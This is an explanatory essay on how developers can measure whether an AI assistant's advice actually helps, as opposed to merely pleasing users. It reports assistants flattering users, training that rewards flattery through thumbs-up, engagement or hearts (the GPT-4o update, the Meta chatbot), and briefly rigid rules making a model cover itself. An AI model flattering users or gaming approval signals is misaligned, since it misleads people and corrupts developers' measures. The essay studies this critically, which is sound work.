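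Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm. If so, these doctors would closely resemble an assistant that wins approval by telling people what they want to hear. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to doctors, so illness might explain the link. Seriously ill people may see their doctors more often, depend on them more and appreciate them more, and they are also more likely to die. To test this explanation, the researchers left out patients who rated their own health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases. The extra risk of death rose to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation but can't rule out differences that the survey did not measure.

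Critics also cited studies in which more satisfied patients had better outcomes, including fewer deaths in hospital. The physician Brenda Sirovich, in a response quoted in the MetaFilter post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, found it worrying that the excess in deaths was so much larger than the excess in hospital admissions. If extra treatment were causing the deaths, one might expect the largest difference to be in treatment. So the study gives reason to doubt that satisfaction is a good measure of care, but it does not establish that pleasing patients causes more deaths.

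### Luck

Luck can make good advice turn out badly or bad advice turn out well, as when someone is advised to put his savings into a lottery ticket and wins. People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this **outcome bias** in 1988, after experiments in which people rated the same decision, such as a doctor's choice to operate, as better when they read that it had turned out well. Asking users later whether they would want the same advice again is meant to separate the advice from luck, but users who have just been lucky or unlucky may still judge the advice by its result.

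Recording outcomes directly avoids this bias in the user's judgement, but each outcome still depends heavily on chance. Suppose one kind of advice works 70% of the time and another works 50% of the time, and a developer compares pairs of users, one following each. Only the better advice succeeds in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, only the worse advice succeeds in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, and both users get the same result in the remaining 50%. If the developer trained a preference model on these pairs, half of them would provide no information about which advice is better, and three in ten of the rest would favour the worse advice.

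More cases solve this problem. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for follow-up replies, the number needed to tell the two kinds of advice apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

in each group. If only three-quarters of users follow the better advice, and the rest succeed half the time anyway, its success rate falls to 65% and the number rises to about 166. This is within easy reach of a company with millions of users, as long as it can find out what happened to them. It is also the main advantage of outcomes over immediate ratings, because luck that falls equally on both groups averages out and the effect of flattery on ratings does not.

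Bad advice is harder to detect when it rarely causes serious harm. If a user asks whether to see a doctor about a mole and the assistant tells him not to worry, he will usually be fine. If one form of reassurance led to a serious missed diagnosis in 1% of cases and another in 2%, the developer would need about 2,300 cases in each group to detect the difference, and might have to wait years for the diagnoses. Until then, nearly all the recorded outcomes would look good for both.

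Asking experienced people to predict the result would be much quicker than waiting for it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) had teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others who regularly give advice compare answers to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline, without telling them who had written each answer. These raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when asked which advice would do more good in the long run. But nobody followed the advice, so the study can't show whether the predictions were right. The raters may have favoured the same clarity and warmth that users reward with a thumbs-up. A developer would have to check some of their predictions against real results before using the rest as labels.

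### What counts as a good result

Whether a deposit was returned can be checked, but many questions have no agreed measure of success. When a user asks whether to leave her husband, a developer that counts marriages saved will reward advice to stay. A developer that counts her reported happiness after six months may reward advice to leave, and might judge that advice differently after two years or after hearing from the children. The donation experiment has the same problem. If the chatbot had persuaded people to give more, the charity would have called that a success, but a participant behind on his rent might not.

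Researchers can make such questions measurable by choosing a standard first. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI financial advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending patterns recommended in standard economic models. By that standard, the assistants recommended too little gradual drawdown of savings in retirement. A retired woman who wants to leave her house and savings to her children might not consider that a mistake. Who should choose the standard is a separate dispute, but a developer that trains on outcomes has already chosen one, even if it hasn't stated its choice.

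General well-being may not be a neutral measure of advice, even though almost everyone wants it. In the British trial, people who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who discussed a hobby. An assistant trained on same-day well-being could therefore learn to steer worried users towards talking about hobbies. Success rates have a similar flaw, because an assistant rewarded whenever the user achieves the goal can do well by recommending easy goals, such as applying only for jobs that the user is almost certain to get.

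These difficulties are greatest in some of the conversations where flattery is most common. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports Anthropic's finding that 27% of personal guidance conversations were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. Outcomes are much harder to define for a relationship than for a debt, a job application or a course of physiotherapy. Anthropic's grader also found far more sycophancy in conversations about relationships than in guidance conversations overall.

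## The view that behaviour over time reveals endorsement

After an assistant advises someone about separating from their partner, the company can see whether that person opened it again that week, what they asked about, and whether they mentioned the earlier advice, though nobody can look up whether separating was right. The company has such records for every user, while only 11% of conversations in the clinic-visit trial led to an answer after two weeks. People who hold this view want to use the few answers available to interpret the records of behaviour.

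The company would first follow up with a sample of users to ask whether the advice had helped. It would then fit a model that predicts their answers from their behaviour, and apply it to conversations without a follow-up. If 80% of the sampled users who came back a week later with good news also endorsed the advice, every other conversation with that pattern would score 0.8. This is a behaviour-based surrogate like the one in the invented example, but it uses more than a thumbs-up. Ten thousand answers could produce scores for a hundred million conversations. The company could average the scores to compare versions of the assistant, or use them as a reward signal.

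### What each signal could mean

Users don't do these things in order to rate an answer, so each has more than one possible explanation:

| What the user does | If the assistant helps | If the assistant flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Comes back | The last answer worked, so they bring a new problem | They want more reassurance, often about the same problem |
| Doesn't come back | The problem is solved | They found out that the praise was empty |
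| Rephrases the question | The answer missed the point, or helped them see what to ask | They want even warmer approval, or rarely rephrase because the first answer agreed with them |
| Copies the answer | They plan to use it | They want to show someone that they were right |
| Reports back | The advice worked | They followed the advice and feel vindicated, but don't know the result yet |
| Corrects the assistant | It got a fact wrong | They dispute a fair criticism until it gives in |
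| Voices regret in a later chat | Sound advice met bad luck | They have learned that the advice was bad |

Copying, rephrasing and correcting usually happen before the user has acted on the advice, so they share the main weakness of a thumbs-up. Regret and reports of results come later and are more informative, but the user has to volunteer them. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a tenant who got her deposit back and a tenant who gave up both stop asking about it. If they still ask the assistant for recipes, the company can infer that they have some trust in it, but not which of them recovered the deposit.

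Combinations of signals can be more informative than any one of them. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports that satisfaction fell most sharply when users kept making similar requests while the answers became less and less relevant. Satisfaction also depended on whether the assistant recovered from early mistakes. A score based only on the number of messages would miss both patterns.

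### Tests on real conversations

Users often comment on answers but seldom praise them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. In the later stages of a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, mostly rephrasing, corrections or requests for something missing. When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect this feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

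The praise was also an unreliable sign of quality. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request, and some did so to encourage it to go further. Training on this praise would reward compliance with such requests, much as training on thumbs ratings can reward agreement.

Complaints may be more useful, since they indicate what to change. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without the complaint. An automatic scorer given only the original question preferred the rewrite based on the complaint in 19% of comparisons. When the scorer was also given the complaint, it did so in 48%. Training on the rewrites improved results on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

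In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that automatic judges are the problem. They planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked models to improve them. Simulated user feedback raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, a strong judge model that compared the two revisions chose the successful one only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

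The results for planted errors are more reliable, because human checks agreed closely with the automatic measure of whether an error had been fixed. For real complaints, agreement was only slightly better than chance. Even so, the study suggests that users' corrections contain information that models lack, and that a developer shouldn't reject a behavioural signal just because an automatic judge detects no benefit.

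For personal advice, though, "resolved" has a drawback as a measure of success, because it means that the new answer did what the user asked. If a man objects to being told that he treated his sister unfairly, an assistant that takes it back has resolved his complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove feedback that would not apply to other users, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. That filter might remove the man's objection, but they designed it to separate general faults from personal tastes, not to judge whether an objection is fair.

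Research on programmers faces less of this difficulty, because failing code gives programmers a concrete reason to complain. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats thanks in the next message as a sign of satisfaction and an error report as a sign of dissatisfaction. Its manual reviews matched a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. The reviewers and the model therefore interpreted the transcripts in similar ways, but the programmers themselves might have disagreed with both.

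*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses similar rules but adds a "Cannot Judge" label for messages that don't show whether the user was satisfied, such as a new error message pasted without comment. It also treats an apology from the assistant as strong evidence that the user was dissatisfied with the previous answer. This rule would work badly for personal advice, because a sycophantic assistant also apologises to users who are wrong, and the rule would then count its honest first answer as a failure.

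In a Meta study, Han and colleagues tested whether new Meta AI users' first-day ratings predicted whether they would still be active between days 8 and 14. Users had 8% higher odds of staying active for every ten percentage points more of their first-day answers that they gave a heart. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for first-day use, but people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, whatever the quality of the advice. And if flattery increases both hearts and return visits, the correlation between them is not evidence that either one measures help.

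### When people do what they would rather not

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an assumption called revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can mislead even a company that cares only about its users. In their example, a guest at a party eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by looking at the empty bowl.

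Their model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the person still wants more on reflection. There is also a probability *p* that impulse carries them on to the next item regardless, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness". An item is worth *v* on average while they still want it and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. For people who choose to visit, the expected results are:

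session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, these formulas give:

| Content | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 items | 5 |
| Holds real interest longer (q = 0.89, p = 0) | 9 items | 9 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 items | 1 |
| As moreish as users will accept (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 10 items | 0 |

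A company that sees sessions grow from five items to nine can't tell whether it has nearly doubled the value to users or removed most of it. If it can change only *p*, making sessions as long as possible reduces the net value to zero. Any further increase makes users abandon the platform, even though the company's figures had steadily improved until then.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell which case applies. The company can run a small survey to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. It can count how many people visit as well as how long they stay, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign. It can also prompt users to take a break, because those who leave right away were probably continuing on impulse.

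Someone who asks an assistant every evening whether an ex-partner still loves them may be like the guest with the crisps. But flattery can create a further problem. The model assumes that users eventually quit because they can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, but a person who believes undeserved praise overestimates that value and has no reason to stop.

### Inferring value from when people return

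Kleinberg and colleagues showed that behaviour within a session can't separate impulse from value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at when people start the next session. Their method is for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees. It uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a user visits at time *t* is

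λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is the user's basic rate of visits, and the sum covers all earlier sessions, at times *t′*. Each session triggers α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through its value to the user. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, respectively.

Take β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values in the paper's main simulations, and measure time in days. Compare a session that is mostly moreish (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) with one that is mostly useful (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4):

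| | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits per day, immediately afterwards | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Extra visits per day, one day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Extra visits triggered in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both sessions bring the user back equally often, but the timing of the return visits distinguishes them. Given enough visits after varied sessions, the method finds the values of α and β that make the observed times most probable. It can then recommend content similar to what produced the lasting effect.

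The method depends on the assumption that the effect of impulse on behaviour fades faster than the effect of value. When Agarwal and colleagues made both effects fade at the same rate in a simulation, the error in estimating the user's two sets of preferences was very high. They acknowledge that the model leaves out long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning without meeting their long-term goals. But they cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect the method to point in the right direction on average.

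For an assistant, the assumption could fail in both directions. The appeal of flattery may last, since many of the people who protested against the removal of GPT-4o had used it for months. And good help may remove the need for more help. The tenant never has to ask about her deposit again if she gets the best answer the first time, but α₂ can't fall below zero, so the model can't credit an answer for making visits unnecessary.

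Real data would bring other problems. The proof that the method works assumes that the content of a session doesn't depend on when earlier visits happened. But someone who returns to an assistant an hour after a conversation about a quarrel will probably want to talk about the quarrel. The tests also used only simulated data, and the one that varied the fading rates used about a million sessions from a single invented user. To get that many sessions, a company would have to pool data from many people and assume that they respond alike.

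### Tying behaviour to a trusted signal

A company can also choose one user action whose meaning it trusts, called an **anchor**, and use it to interpret users' other actions. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this with three days of Twitter notification data. Their anchor was the "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

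A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how the company can use one rarely pressed button to interpret other behaviour. Suppose half of all notifications are valuable, and users press the button on 1% of all notifications. Since they never press it on valuable ones, they must press it on 2% of the worthless ones. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications whose video they watched, then 0.4/2 = 20% of those were worthless and 80% were valuable. The company can do the same for replies, clicks or any combination of actions without deciding by hand how much each should count.

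The real calculation also has to account for how one action leads to another. Twitter users were more likely to press the button after opening a notification, probably because they had to see the tweet before they could dislike it. A version of the model that ignored this gave a 44% probability that users valued a notification they had opened, below the 50% assumed for notifications in general. After the researchers included the link between opening a notification and pressing the button, the estimate was 69% for opening a notification, 84% for following a link in the tweet and 93% for replying.

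Milli and colleagues judged the model partly by whether this ranking made sense. They recommend comparing it with survey answers about what users value, which would be a stronger test. They also had to supply some figures themselves, for example by assuming that notifications sent at random had no value.

The central assumption is that the anchor means the same thing whatever else the user has done. This ruled out Twitter's "Favorite" button, which people also used to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Meta's hearts would be a poor anchor for the same reason, since users often use them to close a chat on a pleasant note. A better anchor for an assistant company might be a later message in which the user clearly blames the assistant's advice for a bad result.

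Even such a complaint could be an unreliable anchor if flattery makes users less likely to send one. Suppose 2% of the invented novelists who didn't endorse a candid answer later complain about it, but only 0.5% of those who didn't endorse a flattering one do. Complaints then come from 0.7% of all recipients of candid answers and 0.275% of all recipients of flattering ones. A company that applies the 2% rate to both groups will conclude that 65% of candid answers and 86% of flattering ones helped. The first estimate is correct, but the second is almost twice the true figure of 45%.

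### A score learned before the flattery began

The same problem affects the original plan of learning from follow-ups. In the first version of the novelists' example, the company fitted its score to candid and flattering answers together. In practice, it would often fit the score to an existing version of the assistant and then use it to judge a new one. Suppose the existing version gives only candid answers. The company follows up those 1,000 users and learns that 74% endorse an answer they gave a thumbs-up and 43% endorse one they didn't. It then tests a new version that flatters everyone, and 80% of users give it a thumbs-up:

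predicted endorsement = 0.80 × 74% + 0.20 × 43% ≈ 68%

The existing version scores 65%, so the company releases the new one. True endorsement falls to 45%.

The score fails because it treats users who behave alike as equally likely to endorse an answer later, whichever kind of answer they received. Only 50% of users who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up later endorse it, and only 25% of those who received one but didn't give it a thumbs-up do. Flattery changed how likely users were to endorse an answer after giving it a thumbs-up, as well as how often they gave one.

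Recording more behaviour doesn't help if flattery also makes people return more often and correct the assistant less, because those signals push the score in the same wrong direction. The April 2025 update of GPT-4o did better than its rivals on both user preference and daily return, so it would also have scored better on a surrogate that combined the two.

Accurate predictions on past versions of an assistant give little assurance that a behaviour will remain a good sign of satisfaction once the assistant is trained on it. The scores from Meta's model for predicting hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave across ten earlier versions of its chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts. After Meta trained on hearts, their number still rose as predicted, but they became a worse sign of satisfaction, because some of the increase came with needless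 goodbyes.

### Refreshing the score

Supporters of this view reply that the company should collect new follow-up answers for each version and fit the score again. Milli and colleagues also recommend regular updates, because the meaning of behaviour changes even without flattery. When Twitter began to play videos automatically, for example, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that the user valued it.

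A refresh works well in the novelists' example. New follow-ups show the rates of 50% and 25%, and the flattering version's score drops from 68% to the correct 45%. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, detecting an error this large takes about 34 replies, which means inviting roughly 300 users if 11% reply. Detecting a smaller error takes many more replies, about 4,500 if the predicted score is 65% and the true score is 63%.

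But once the company has these replies, it can estimate the new version's endorsement from them directly, without a score. The score is still useful for judging single conversations, so that training can reward some answers and not others, but refitting it may not be enough for this purpose. Suppose the new version flatters half of its users. A score refitted to all users gets the average right, at 55%, but it still ranks flattering answers slightly above candid ones, as in the first version of the example, unless the company also records which answers were flattering.

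Refreshing also takes time. OpenAI released the April 2025 update about a month after the previous version. If it had asked users about their advice after three months, the answers about the previous version would have arrived about two months after the update replaced it. A company could instead ask after one week, if it had checked that early answers predict later ones, or release new versions less often. But the model changes much faster than that during training, so for most of training the score would be based on a different model's advice.

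Any bias in who replies to the follow-ups will also carry over into each refreshed score. Users who never notice that flattery misled them will endorse the advice in every survey, so the score will count their satisfaction as help.

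## The view that answers should be judged by a stated standard

People who hold this view want developers to describe good help in writing and have people or models grade answers against that description. They conclude that flattery can distort any judgement collected from users, because surveys and behavioural scores cannot detect flattery that users never notice, and outcomes are often unknown or disputed.

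A grader applying a stated standard can score an answer as soon as the assistant produces it, so nobody has to wait three months to learn that it overpraised a novel. The grader can also use information the user lacks. Given the relevant law, for example, it could mark down the answer that misled the tenant about her deposit. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's head of model behavior said the company was thinking about more "objective" and scalable ways to evaluate sycophancy, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025).

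### What the developers have written

In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant's purpose is to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On questions with objective answers, the facts it gives should stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses. When users ask for a critique of their own work, the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also rules out white lies. For example, if a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the assistant shouldn't say it is sure she will.

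In one of the Spec's examples of good and bad answers, a user asks about a definition of the US electoral college and says the definition seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects both an answer that calls the definition great and one that criticizes it to match the user's opinion. The company still revises these rules. Its August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

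Anthropic's standard also covers the user's longer relationship with the assistant. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if that person has said they want to become a better programmer.

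### From a document to a score

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Spec, each with a rubric that briefly describes what compliance means in that case. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation with the tested model's answer, and the rubric, then scores the answer from 1 to 7 and explains the score. OpenAI runs the grader five times and takes the median, which keeps one stray score from deciding the result. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance, so an answer with scores of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7 passes, although its average is only 5.4.

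OpenAI built this suite for evaluation, but a developer can use the same kind of score as a reward signal. The grader can also pick the better of two answers, and the developer can train a preference model on its choices. Anthropic did this in 2022 in its constitutional AI method, but the grader replaced human raters only in judging whether answers were harmless. People still judged helpfulness, where a taste for flattery is most likely to affect the result.

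Consider an invented user, Tom, who plans to put £60,000 of savings into a café. His plan assumes 400 customers a day on a street with 500 passers-by, so four in five of them would have to come in. He writes that he is resigning on Friday and asks the assistant to tell him the plan is brilliant. A grader scores three possible answers from 1 to 7 on candour, respect for his goals, and evidence:

| Answer | Candour | Goals | Evidence | Average |
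|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the plan brilliant and gives accurate advice on licences and equipment | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Points out the customer numbers and tells him to forget the café | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Points out the numbers, suggests a weekend stall to test demand before he resigns, and leaves the decision to him | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |

The third answer scores highest by a wide margin, but the flattering answer beats the blunt one. If the model hasn't yet learned to write answers like the third, training could push it towards flattery. The flattering answer ranks above the blunt one partly because the second criterion is vaguely worded. It gets 7 for respecting Tom's goals if his goal is to hear praise and get started. If his goal is a café that survives its first year, it might get 3, which would lower its average to 3.0 and put it last. The developer could also cap each answer's total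 at its candour score, so that good advice on coffee machines can't make up for a false verdict on the plan.

Rigid criteria can cause other problems. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. Similarly, a rule that every critique must name a fault could teach a model to invent faults in good work. Anthropic therefore prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, though it accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

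### Whether grading reduces sycophancy

A written standard does little if training rewards something else. The Spec already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out. In its first post about the update, OpenAI said it starts from the Spec's principles and uses signals such as thumbs ratings to teach models how to apply them. The ratings could therefore influence what "don't be sycophantic" meant in practice. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

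Guo and Wolfe report that OpenAI's newer models follow the Spec more closely, with compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures are weak evidence that grading reduces sycophancy, because they cover the whole Spec, including instruction-following and dangerous content, and the models differ in many ways besides how OpenAI graded their answers in training. Part of the increase comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, was also the grader, and it may favour answers like its own. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, so they might not reveal flattery that develops over weeks or under pressure from the user.

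A better test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that a grader penalises sycophancy in only one of them, and then compare the two on real conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this in their experiment with kind-sounding criteria. Their results suggest that grading against badly chosen principles can make sycophancy worse.

Even with good principles, the grader has to apply them correctly. To check this, Guo and Wolfe wrote hypothetical answers to each prompt, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the grader's. When they disagreed, a further review determined whether the rubric, the grader or the person was wrong. This is a sensible way to test whether the grader applies the Spec as intended, but it doesn't show whether a marriage counsellor would approve of the relationship advice that passes. Bhattacharjee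 and colleagues' sycophancy grader matched human labels in 92% of cases, but the researchers, not outside experts, supplied those labels.

Model graders may also favour agreement, as users do, because developers train them partly on human preferences. A model that tells both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, as models often did in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, may rate such answers highly. But models may be better at recognising bad answers than at avoiding writing them. Automatic judges in the experiments by Williams and colleagues recognised the harmful therapy answers, though they were less reliable with the subtler manipulation in the booking task.

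Training also tends to reinforce flattering answers that a grader wrongly passes. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 8% of flattering answers. If the model writes eight flattering answers to the same prompt, and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.92⁸, or about 49%. Training then rewards that answer and others like it. So a grader that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can still teach a model to flatter in ways the grader doesn't recognise. One way to check for this weakness is to give the grader the same critique of a poem twice, once with a note that the poet hopes for praise and once with a note that she wants criticism. The candour score should be the same both times.

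### The objection that this is paternalism

Tom's case was easy because his own figures were against him. For many personal questions, the developer also has to supply the values. Suppose a woman asks how to keep her job while caring at home for her father, who has dementia. A developer who equates well-being with rest and independence will score an answer that helps her do this lower than one that urges her to look at care homes. But she may think caring for her father is the most important thing she will ever do. The assistant would then be promoting the developer's idea of a good life over hers.

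A user can argue with an overbearing friend or doctor, and friends and doctors don't all follow the same document. A large developer can apply one standard in private conversations with hundreds of millions of people, few of whom will ever read it. The developer may also have trouble discovering that its standard is wrong, because when users dislike the advice, it can reply that people often dislike candour. A company that considers users' approval unreliable has a ready excuse for ignoring anyone who disagrees. OpenAI could use that excuse to dismiss the users who protested when it replaced GPT-4o.

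OpenAI shares some of this concern. It does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also does not expect more intelligent models to solve the problem, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh values against each other.

In *Nudge* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defended measures that influence people's choices, such as enrolling workers in a pension by default while letting them opt out. Sunstein has proposed a test for when such influence is acceptable: it should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Urging the woman to look at care homes fails this test if she thinks her life is worse for it, even if the advice scores well on the developer's standard. Warning Tom passes if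 he is glad that someone stopped him.

The test doesn't always give a single result, as Sunstein acknowledged in 2018, because influence can change what people want. After a candid answer, Tom might keep his job and be glad of it. After an encouraging one, he might open the café, lose half his savings and still be glad he tried. Since he would be content either way, the developer can't use the test to decide which answer is better.

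### Limits on the developer's authority

One reply to the objection is to limit the standard to honesty. The assistant would tell Tom that his plan depends on four in five passers-by, but leave it to him whether the café is worth the risk. OpenAI often makes the same distinction in its examples. In one, a user whose feelings have changed faces a big life decision, and OpenAI rejects an answer that tells them it is time to move on. In another, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI rejects an answer that begins by asking them to justify the venture ethically.

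Even an honest critic has to decide what to mention. The Spec contains two answers to a user who wants an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. OpenAI rejects the one that praises the poem without mentioning that it departs from the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved answer mentions the pattern, but also calls the poem "unique and evocative", which some readers would consider flattery. An honesty standard is also of little use in judging the case of someone who asks for reassurance every night and gets a reasonable, truthful reply each time.

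Users could instead choose how much the assistant challenges them. Anderson and colleagues suggest three roles: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with the user, and a coach that challenges them. They want companies to disclose what each role is optimised for, so that users know what they are choosing. This gives users more control, but those who enjoy flattery may never choose the coach. Anderson and colleagues concede that companies can still steer users through defaults, labels and interface design, and they want someone to audit these design choices.

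Anderson and colleagues also want the assistant to give a brief reason when it disagrees, based on the evidence or on goals the user has stated. If it tells Tom that "four in five passers-by would have to buy something", he can check the claim, and correct the figure if he had counted passers-by only on a wet Tuesday. He couldn't do much with "this seems unwise". Given a reason, the woman caring for her father could see that the assistant was prioritizing her rest, and tell it that she had already made up her mind.

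Users can also have the right to overrule the assistant. Even the edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) in force during the GPT-4o update made many instructions easy to override, to "avoid being paternalistic". The October 2025 version lets users switch off the rule against sycophancy, but only by an explicit instruction. The assistant may not infer from a user's mood that they would prefer a comforting falsehood.

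Tom's message shows how hard this rule can be to apply. "Tell me it's brilliant" could be an explicit instruction or a nervous request for reassurance before he resigns. A reasonable assistant could mention the customer numbers once, then help him with the café if he decides to go ahead. Askell and colleagues recommend something similar when a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to do it the programmer's way. The drawback of giving users this freedom is that those who insist on flattery can get it.

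### Checking the standard itself

Some parts of a standard don't need users' endorsement. Anyone can check by arithmetic that Tom's plan needs four in five passers-by, and a developer can test whether the assistant states different facts when the user's opinion changes. But these checks can't show whether a standard of well-being is right about the woman and her father.

Developers can ask members of the public whether they agree with a standard. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. Such surveys can expose values that few people outside the company share. But people who support candour in general may still resent candid criticism of their own café.

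Experts can judge whether an answer follows good practice, but someone still has to show that the practice helps people who use an assistant. The well-being markers proposed by Anderson and colleagues also need to be checked against outcomes. For the woman caring for her father, choosing which outcomes matter again raises the question of whose values to use.

Anthropic's wording makes the user's own judgement hard to avoid, because claiming that Tom would endorse an answer on reflection is a prediction about Tom. The best available evidence for it is what people like him say once they know more. A developer can therefore grade each answer without waiting for later endorsement, but it needs some later endorsements to check the standard. It could randomly give users answers that score high or low, and ask them afterwards which ones helped. A standard that favours candour would pass this test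 with the invented novelists, who later endorsed more of the candid answers.

If the flattering answers had done better, the developer would have had to decide whether its standard was wrong or the users were still deceived. A developer that always concludes the users were deceived isn't testing its standard. To test it, the developer could give the novelists an independent editor's report before asking the question, and commit in advance to revising the standard if those who had read the report still preferred the flattering answer.

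## Whether users notice that flattery misled them

The novelists would learn something from an editor's report that many of them might never learn on their own. Follow-up questions and records of behaviour can reveal flattery only if users eventually find out about it, so the case for using both depends on how often that happens.

### Why users' reactions may not be enough

Consider two more invented novelists, Ana and Ben. The assistant praised both their books. Ana's was good, so the praise was accurate. Ben's wasn't ready, but he never finds this out. Both give a thumbs-up, come back the next week for help with a letter to agents, and tell a researcher three months later that the answer helped. No calculation from these reactions can tell Ana from Ben. In general terms, the argument goes like this:

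1. The developer has a record of each user's reactions, such as ratings, return visits and follow-up answers. Call this record D.
2. Suppose that users like Ben, whom the assistant misled without their knowing it, produce every possible record as often as users like Ana, whom it helped. Then P(D | misled) = P(D | helped).
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the assistant misled a particular user are: odds after seeing D = odds before × P(D | misled) / P(D | helped).
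4. The fraction equals 1, so the odds don't change, whatever D contains.

Any score that the developer computes from D has the same problem, because it adds no information to D. Having more users doesn't help either. An assistant that misleads one in ten contented users would leave the same records as one that misleads half of them, so the developer couldn't learn even the overall share who were misled.

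To separate Ana from Ben, the developer needs information beyond their reactions, such as a publisher's decision, the opinion of someone who has read both manuscripts, or a grader's comparison of the assistant's praise with each book. Users like Ben may react slightly differently from users like Ana, for example by coming back more often for reassurance. But the developer wouldn't know that frequent visits were a bad sign until outside information had identified some users like Ben.

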